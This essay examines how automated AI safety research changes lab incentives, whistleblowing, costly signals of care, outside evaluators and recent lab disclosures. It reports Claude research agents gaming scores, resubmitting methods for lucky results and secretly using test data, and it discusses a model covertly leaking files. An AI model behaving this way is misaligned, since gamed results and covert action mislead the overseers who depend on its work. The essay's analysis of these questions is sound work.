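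But some safety research is as easy to automate as anything else. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents a well-known safety problem, whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Researchers score solutions by how much they close the gap between the weak model's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring method, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. Their solution didn't work nearly as well on full-sized models. AI can apparently work very well on a safety question once somebody has defined a numerical measure of success, but deciding which measure would show that a model is safe remains much harder.

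If AI replaces capabilities researchers first, a lab would no longer need to please its engineers by funding safety research, but it would still need expensive people for the hardest part of that research. The talent motive would therefore disappear before safety research became cheap enough for the lab to fund without that motive.

The remaining safety researchers wouldn't necessarily gain bargaining power from being hard to replace. They could make demands only if the lab wanted their work for some reason besides pleasing its engineers, such as needing it to sell its agents to banks or meet a legal duty. Otherwise, the lab could let them go.

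### Fewer people who can object

Staff also contribute to safety in ways other than attracting funding for it. They notice problems, argue with managers, refuse to take part, and sometimes talk to journalists or officials. If employees hadn't talked, the public might never have learned that OpenAI's superalignment team didn't get the chips it was promised.

A simple calculation shows how quickly this check could weaken. Suppose that n employees know about a serious problem that managers want to hide, and that each has a chance p of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them does so is

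1 − (1 − p)^n

If 200 employees know about a problem and each has a 2% chance of speaking out, the chance that at least one does is about 98%. If only ten know, it is 18%. This assumes that employees decide independently. Real employees influence each other, so 98% is too high for a company where most people have come to think alike, but the chance would still fall a lot if ten people knew instead of 200. Those ten would probably also be senior people with a great deal of money in the company's shares.

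Automation can weaken informal checks before anyone loses a job. An employee quoted by Anthropic says people used to ask each other for small favours, such as help getting a script to run. Claude is faster, but the employee calls each request to it "a lost bid for human collaboration". Those conversations also let people learn what other teams are working on, so a worried engineer might find out through them that someone else is worried too.

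Political writers have long made a similar argument about armies. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) explains that a government depends on police and soldiers who come from the population and can refuse some orders, which limits how badly it can mistreat that population. AI systems that did the same jobs would remove both restraints. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warned that military AI could let a small group rule by force without the cooperation of citizen soldiers. A lab has much less power over people than an army does, but its managers depend on their staff in the same way. As AI does more of the staff's work, anyone who wanted to take over the lab or misuse its models would need fewer people to agree.

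Employees don't always use their power to protect safety. In 2023 OpenAI's staff forced out directors who worried about catastrophic risks. If the board had faced ten employees instead of 770, it could probably have kept Sam Altman out. Automation would give a lab's formal decision-makers more power. That could help if the lab had a careful board with real authority, but it would also make it easier for a reckless chief executive to get their way.

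AI can also add checks. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. A lab could also assign thousands of agents to look for signs of misconduct in its records. But a reviewer that catches engineers' mistakes may be useless against a manager who controls what it reviews and who sees its reports.

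### Could AI systems refuse instead?

Anthropic wants Claude to provide some of the resistance that people would have provided. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic's models should think and behave, notes that people who seize power illegitimately have usually needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and employees. Because AI could make that cooperation unnecessary, the constitution asks Claude to think of itself as one of these "many hands" and refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

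*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* offered a similar hope, that AI systems designed to act on human values would be unlikely to stage a coup for a ruling elite. In some ways a model could be a better safeguard than an employee, because it has no job or shares to lose. If every copy refused an order, managers couldn't give it to a more obedient colleague.

A plot that needs 1,000 people to cooperate has to win over people with many different consciences, but a thousand copies of Claude don't make independent decisions. If an argument persuades one copy that a request is legitimate, it will probably persuade nearly all of them, and a mistake in training would affect them all at once. Because the copies are identical, a thousand of them might count for little more than one in the formula for whistleblowers.

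A lab also has more control over its models than over its staff. Anthropic doesn't choose what its engineers believe, but it could train the next version of Claude to be more compliant. The constitution is therefore Anthropic's promise to build a model that would resist Anthropic. That promise would be most convincing if outsiders could check that the model used inside the company is the one the constitution describes. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models don't fully fit the constitution, so the safeguard may not cover every model a lab uses for its own research.

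The constitution also generally asks Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, because Claude's values might be wrong. Claude can follow both instructions by openly declining to help and leaving the decision to people. Human employees can also resign, join a competitor or testify in court. A model that secretly copied files to a journalist might be exposing a crime, or it might have misunderstood an ordinary business decision, so a lab would have good reason to train it not to do this.

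Even if Claude reliably refused to help with illegitimate seizures of power, that would replace only part of the check that staff place on a lab. The constitution's "many hands" passage concerns such seizures, and cutting a safety budget by half isn't one. An engineer might resign over the cut and hurt the lab by leaving. Claude can't take a job at OpenAI, so Anthropic doesn't need to fund safety research to keep it.

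### Researchers who expect the window to close

Axios reports that some researchers believe their skills will earn such high pay for only a short time. Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology workers, said even engineers with a lot of money in shares often ask what would happen if their well-paid careers ended.

The belief that AI will soon replace researchers could weaken talent as a reason to fund safety research years before AI replaces anyone. An engineer who expects to earn $5 million a year for another 20 years can easily give up 10% of it to work for a careful employer. Someone who expects only three more such years may want to save every dollar, and resigning in protest in the first year could cost them most of what they will ever earn. Amodei's reported worry about recruits who come for the money fits this explanation, though Anthropic's soaring share price would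 have attracted such people anyway.

Researchers who care about safety could draw the opposite conclusion and use their influence while they have it. DeepMind's union organisers gave this as a reason for seeking recognition now. The most useful concessions would be ones that don't depend on staff staying hard to replace, such as a contractual right to speak to regulators, a published rule that is hard for the company to break, or a formal vote. Anthropic plans to give its employees shares that carry votes on a few matters, and an employee whom AI could easily replace would have the same kind of vote as any other. But it will issue those shares only to employees, so if the company shrank to a few dozen people, management would choose nearly all of the voters.

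## Does safety research still prove anything once AI can produce it cheaply?

Outsiders can't directly observe how careful a lab is, so some of them judge it by the safety research it publishes. That is reasonable as long as such research is too expensive for a careless lab to imitate. But AI agents can now do some kinds of safety research for a few dollars an hour, and careless labs can use them too.

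### How a costly signal works

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how spending can reveal a hidden quality. His main example was education. Suppose employers can't tell which applicants are able, but able people find it easier to get a degree. If the higher salary that comes with a degree justifies the effort only for able people, only they will get degrees. Employers can then treat a degree as evidence of ability, even if the course taught nothing useful.

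The same reasoning applies to labs. Suppose the trust of customers and officials is worth $50 million to a lab, and a convincing safety research programme costs a careful lab $30 million and a careless one $80 million. The careless lab pays more because it must attract researchers who would rather work elsewhere, take engineers off projects it values more, and risk findings that embarrass it. Now suppose automation cuts both costs by 90%, to $3 million and $8 million.

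| | Careful lab | Careless lab |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme before automation | $30 million | $80 million |
| Gain from publishing, if outsiders trust labs that publish | $20 million | −$30 million |
| Cost of the programme after automation | $3 million | $8 million |
| Gain from publishing, if outsiders trust labs that publish | $47 million | $42 million |

Before automation, only the careful lab publishes safety research, so outsiders are right to trust it. Afterwards the careless lab publishes too, and outsiders eventually realise that they can no longer use publishing to tell the two apart. If half of all labs are careful, the trust that comes with publishing might then be worth $25 million instead of $50 million. Both labs keep publishing, because one that stopped would look careless. The careful lab gains $22 million, slightly more than before automation, because its research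 is so much cheaper. The careless lab gains $17 million, up from nothing. If only a quarter of labs are careful, the careful lab's gain falls to $9.5 million, less than half of what it gained before automation.

Outsiders could respond by asking for more research. At the new prices, seven such programmes would cost the careful lab $21 million and the careless one $56 million, so only the careful lab would find them worthwhile. The signal can therefore survive a fall in cost. But if the careless lab no longer pays more than the careful one for the same research, it can match any amount the careful lab can afford. Outsiders also need the time and expertise to tell seven good programmes from seven poor ones.

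Safety research can also reassure people because a lab would lose the money it spends on the research if it cheated, as in Klein and Leffler's model. Cheaper research offers less reassurance because the lab has less to lose.

### Cover letters and scientific papers

AI has already made other signals easy to produce. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers send a short written proposal and a bid. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click data to measure how long the worker had spent on it. They could also see which proposals came from an AI writing tool that the site introduced in April 2023.

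Before AI writing tools were common, a proposal one standard deviation more tailored than average improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, a substantial advantage when bids ranged from $30 to $250. Workers who wrote tailored proposals had made more effort and were more likely to finish the job successfully, so employers had good reason to value tailoring. Once AI writing became widespread, tailoring no longer predicted whether a worker would succeed, and employers were willing to pay much less for it.

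Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without any written signal. In their model, employers would have hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Able workers in the model tend to have higher costs, so they do badly when employers can compare only prices and public profiles. A careful lab could have the same problem if its testing makes its models late or expensive.

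The employers lost almost nothing in the simulation, because lower wages made up for weaker work. AI customers might likewise see little reason to look for a better signal of care, especially since much of the harm from a careless lab would fall on other people.

A signal can even reverse, as it has in scientific writing. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed 2.1 million papers posted to three online archives between January 2018 and June 2024, and identified probable AI use from the wording of the abstracts. Scientists who started using AI then posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, than similar scientists who didn't.

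Kusumegi and colleagues measured the complexity of papers' writing by the length of their sentences and words. Papers with more complex writing were more likely to appear later in a peer-reviewed journal or conference if they showed no sign of AI, but less likely to if they were AI-assisted. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor who still took complex prose as a sign of good science would therefore have favoured the weaker AI-assisted papers.

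The study can't prove that AI caused the reversal. It misses AI text that authors edited heavily, and scientists who use AI may differ in other ways from those who don't. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors may come to rely more on authors' reputations and institutions. If readers of safety research did the same, Anthropic would benefit from its reputation, while a careful new lab would struggle to convince readers that its work is sound.

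Labs also have to interpret signals that take little effort to send. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, repeats that rivals become more interested in a responsible practice once a few of Anthropic's recruits cite it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may mention the practice only to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much safety matters to the people they are trying to hire.

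A safety paper reports results that others can try to reproduce, whereas cover letters and polished prose only describe or present a person's work.

### What safety research now costs

In Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, nine Claude agents working for five days far outperformed two human researchers at getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues put the cost at about $22 an hour per agent, including the computing for its experiments.

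The agents also looked for ways to score well without solving the problem. On math questions, one noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding questions, an agent worked out which model had written each solution and which models tended to be right. Anthropic then tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using its normal training system. The model improved by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance.

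Results were more useful by August. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude agents ten known faults to fix in small open models. The faults included deceiving users, inventing facts and complying with harmful requests. Five agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours, proposing and testing training methods and building on each other's results. Their best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect score. The methods also improved scores on a test the agents had never seen and worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

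For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method. On average, the agents overtook the best human ideas after six hours. But the agents had an advantage because they could try dozens of methods and learn from the scores, while the researchers couldn't revise their ideas. Starting the agents with a human idea didn't improve their results.

An agent cost roughly $4 an hour to run, while Anthropic paid the researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, plus the cost of the chips used to train the models, and one researcher working for eight hours would cost $1,200.

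In an early test on a much larger model, Claude agents trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with about 2,400 examples. The resulting model scored close to the released model on the same ten faults. Those scores measure only part of what makes a model safe, but the test suggests that agents can do some of the work that goes into a commercial product.

Both Anthropic teams published their code, and the agents ran on models that Anthropic sells, so a careless lab could do much of this research for about the same price as a careful one. The careless lab no longer needs to attract people who would rather work elsewhere or take many engineers off other projects, which were two of the reasons it paid more in the example.

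The careless lab might even pay less, because it can skip checking its research. Chen and colleagues used other AI systems to check the agents' code, and they found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 runs, which they excluded. Some agents resubmitted the same method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others secretly used data from the test. If a research programme costs $3 million and checking it costs another $2 million, seven programmes would cost a careful lab $35 million and a careless one $21 million. Publishing many papers might become a reason for suspicion, as complex prose did in AI-assisted science.

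Some safety research remains expensive because nobody has a good way to score it. Chen and colleagues think people should choose or build the tests while agents search for methods that do well on them. Wen and colleagues expect the main difficulty to shift from having ideas to designing evaluations. A lab that invents a good test for a danger nobody could previously measure probably still gives some evidence that it cares about safety, at least until AI can design such tests.

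### How much is there to lose?

Safety research was never a very reliable signal of a lab's commitment to safety. OpenAI publicised its superalignment team while turning down the team's requests for chips, and after years of published safety research, most Americans still weren't convinced that AI companies sincerely want to limit harm. Because the signal was already weak, less is lost when AI makes the research easy to produce.

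Suppose half of all labs are careful, and that 80% of careful labs and 40% of careless ones used to publish good safety research. An outsider who saw good research from a lab could infer a 67% chance that the lab was careful. Once every lab publishes good research, that chance falls to 50%. This is a much smaller loss of information than if only careful labs had published before, when the chance would have fallen from 100% to 50%. The loss probably matters most to job applicants and other specialists, who knew enough to learn something from the papers.

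A noisy signal can still be valuable, though. Galdin and Silbert estimated a correlation of only 0.55 between a worker's ability and how tailored the worker's proposal was, but employers still paid for tailoring.

A better reason not to worry is that outsiders who can check a lab's results don't need its safety research as a sign that it is careful. If an independent evaluator tests the same model that customers use, a careless lab can pass only by making the model behave better.

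This works only if the lab can't choose which results people see. Suppose a careless lab's model has a 10% chance of passing any one safety test. The chance that it passes at least one of n independent tests is

1 − 0.9^n

The chance of at least one favourable result is 41% with five tests and more than 99% with 50. A lab that can run tests for almost nothing can therefore nearly always find a favourable result to publish. Chen and colleagues' system reduces this problem by making agents write a short paper on each method before they see the results. Nobody can change the paper afterwards. A lab could publish all these papers, including those on methods that failed, but outsiders would need access to its records to know that none were missing.

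Cheap agents can also train a model for the particular tests it will face. Some of Anthropic's agents cheated this way by creating training data that imitated the test. Evaluators can keep their tests secret, but tests can do little to verify that a model won't cause a catastrophe in circumstances that have never arisen.

Cheap research may be worth having even if it proves nothing about the lab. In the example, one programme used to cost $30 million, and two labs now produce two programmes for $11 million. If the findings prevent harm, people are better off even though they can no longer tell the labs apart. A careful lab can also use a method that its careless rival published only to look good.

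But the careless lab may not use the method itself. A company that publishes for appearances gets its reward when the paper comes out, so it has no further reason to adopt a technique that slows its model or uses chips it could rent to customers. Applying safety research is therefore better evidence that a lab cares about safety than producing the research alone.

### What stays expensive

| Signal | What the lab gives up | What automation does to the cost | Whether outsiders can check |
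|---|---|---|---|
| Published research | Researchers' time and some chips | Cuts it sharply | Results, but not whether the lab uses them |
| Computing power for safety | Chips for products and new models | Keeps it high | Rarely |
| Moving capabilities staff to safety | Their capabilities work | Cuts it as AI replaces them | Partly |
| Turning down revenue | The revenue | Changes it little | Sometimes |
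| Access for outside evaluators | Secrecy | May raise it | Yes, if evaluators can speak freely |
| Delaying a model | Sales and a place in the race | Probably raises it | Partly |

When agents do most of the research, the computing power a lab gives them is a better measure of its effort than the number of people on its safety team. A chip running a safety experiment can't also train the next model. The same allocation is a larger sacrifice for a careless lab, which gains only a better image, than for a careful lab that wants the research itself. But OpenAI's 20% promise showed that such a figure means little when outsiders can't check it and the company decides what counts as safety.

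*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved more than 100 technical employees to projects such as alignment. They came from teams that train its models and run them efficiently. If each did capabilities work worth $2 million a year, Anthropic gave up more than $200 million a year by moving them. This is a strong signal of commitment to safety while those people are hard to replace. Once AI can do their old jobs, a lab could give up little by moving them, and a similar announcement would be a much weaker signal.

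Turning down revenue is expensive no matter how much research AI does. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms is the clearest case, though it also brought in subscribers. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its commercial lead many times. Mowshowitz replies that the company sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) gives an example on the other side. Zarkesh, who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic before quitting in 2026, says competition has led the company to weaken some safety policies. One was a decision to stop offering customers zero data retention, under which Anthropic doesn't keep their data, and Anthropic later reversed it. A sacrifice is weaker evidence if the company can take it back in a few months.

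### Evaluators inside the lab

When Amodei called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to employees'. It has since started working with them. Altman called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, in a reply quoted by the blogger Manton Reece.

Giving evaluators access fits Spence's model well because it costs a careless lab more than a careful one. Suppose that hosting evaluators costs any lab $5 million, and that embarrassing findings would cost a careful lab another $10 million and a careless one another $100 million. If trust is still worth $50 million, only the careful lab will let evaluators in. Cheap AI doesn't remove this difference and may increase it, because evaluators with their own agents could search far more of a lab's records.

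The example assumes that evaluators can publish what they find. But Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's October assessment. Labs have legitimate secrets to protect, but a careless lab could also use redactions to hide embarrassing findings. Hosting evaluators would then be little riskier for a careless lab than for a careful one, so a lab's willingness to host them would prove little.

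In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's role to that of banking regulators. He argues that banking regulators have an effect because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator invited in by a lab can't fine it or stop a launch. This is a strong objection to relying on evaluators to control labs. It is a weaker objection to treating the access labs give evaluators as a signal, because bad publicity can also be a penalty if the evaluators can speak publicly and the lab can't quietly dismiss them.

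If every lab accepts evaluators, having them no longer distinguishes a careful lab from a careless one. According to Amodei, a White House accord has already recommended similar steps across the industry, and he wants legislation to require them. Outsiders would then learn about each lab from the evaluators' reports, which would be more useful than knowing which labs had volunteered and wouldn't depend on how much anyone's research cost.

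### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns by predicting huge amounts of text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him explaining that the company wanted better alignment and better security for the model's weights than it had. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

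This went further than Anthropic's prospectus had suggested a month earlier, when Mowshowitz concluded that the company wouldn't slow down on its own. But it is still much less than the open-ended pause Anthropic once promised.

Releasing the model six weeks late could be expensive. Anthropic earned $17 billion between July and September, or about $7.8 billion every six weeks, so a 5% drop in sales over that time would cost it about $390 million. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. If AI speeds up research, rivals will achieve more in the same six weeks, so this signal should become more expensive.

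The true cost may be smaller. Anthropic can use the waiting chips to serve customers or improve its existing models, and its researchers can look for better training methods in the meantime. Outsiders also have only Anthropic's word that the model would otherwise have been ready to train in November. Nothing suggests the company misrepresented the delay, but a lab that was late for technical reasons could describe its delay the same way. Evaluators who had seen the original schedule could confirm Anthropic's account.

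Karpf complained in September that Amodei was worried about the pace of AI but not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares. The later delay partly answers this complaint, since the company accepted a setback in the race while preparing to go public. A longer delay, or one that gave a competitor a clear lead, would be better evidence.

### OpenAI's published loss

OpenAI gave up some secrecy on November 22, when *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) disclosed the pretraining loss of the company's models. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Perplexity is another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of four means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely words.

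Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted labs to use this measure to agree on safety standards. Under his proposal, each lab would commit not to go beyond a certain level of loss until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. He acknowledged that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood.

OpenAI released perplexity figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the logarithm of perplexity had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than between 2022 and 2025. Zarkesh writes that labs guard such information more closely than almost anything else, and calls its release "a true olive branch" because OpenAI had no assurance that anyone would reciprocate. Mowshowitz (2026) also thinks, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of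 Intelligence*, that OpenAI made a real sacrifice by publishing it.

Rivals may have learned less than this suggests. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that the sudden improvement fits what people in the industry already knew. OpenAI had failed for two years to train successfully on a larger scale, then applied two years of research at once in a model from about March 2026. The figures also show OpenAI improving very quickly, which could impress investors and recruits, so they were easier to disclose than figures that would embarrass the company.

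Another possible motive Zarkesh raises is that OpenAI may expect a perplexity-based limit to favour it over its competitors. Every way of slowing AI helps some labs more than others, so a lab can sincerely propose a limit that also gives it an advantage.

Suspicion can make even an expensive signal not worth sending. Suppose a disclosure costs a lab $20 million and would be worth $50 million if rivals took it as a sign of good faith. If there is a 30% chance that they will, the expected benefit is $15 million, which is less than the cost, so the lab does better to say nothing. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has a particular reason to be suspicious. It justifies building powerful AI partly by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead, so thinking better of OpenAI would make its own rapid progress harder to defend.

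Anthropic reciprocated 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and welcomed working together on shared measures. OpenAI's disclosure therefore achieved at least part of its purpose. But OpenAI had measured its loss on text from its own private code, so outsiders can't repeat the test. The comparison would be fairer if an independent evaluator tested both companies' models on the same hidden text.

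Kaplan also argued that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not measure the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability. Anthropic warns that a limit on loss would encourage labs to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

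Zarkesh had predicted that there would be reasonable arguments against almost any way of slowing AI, and that even Anthropic might struggle to separate those arguments from its competitive interests. The scores Lorica cites suggest that Kaplan's objection is correct. But OpenAI can't tell from this whether Anthropic would have raised an equally good objection to a limit that favored Anthropic.
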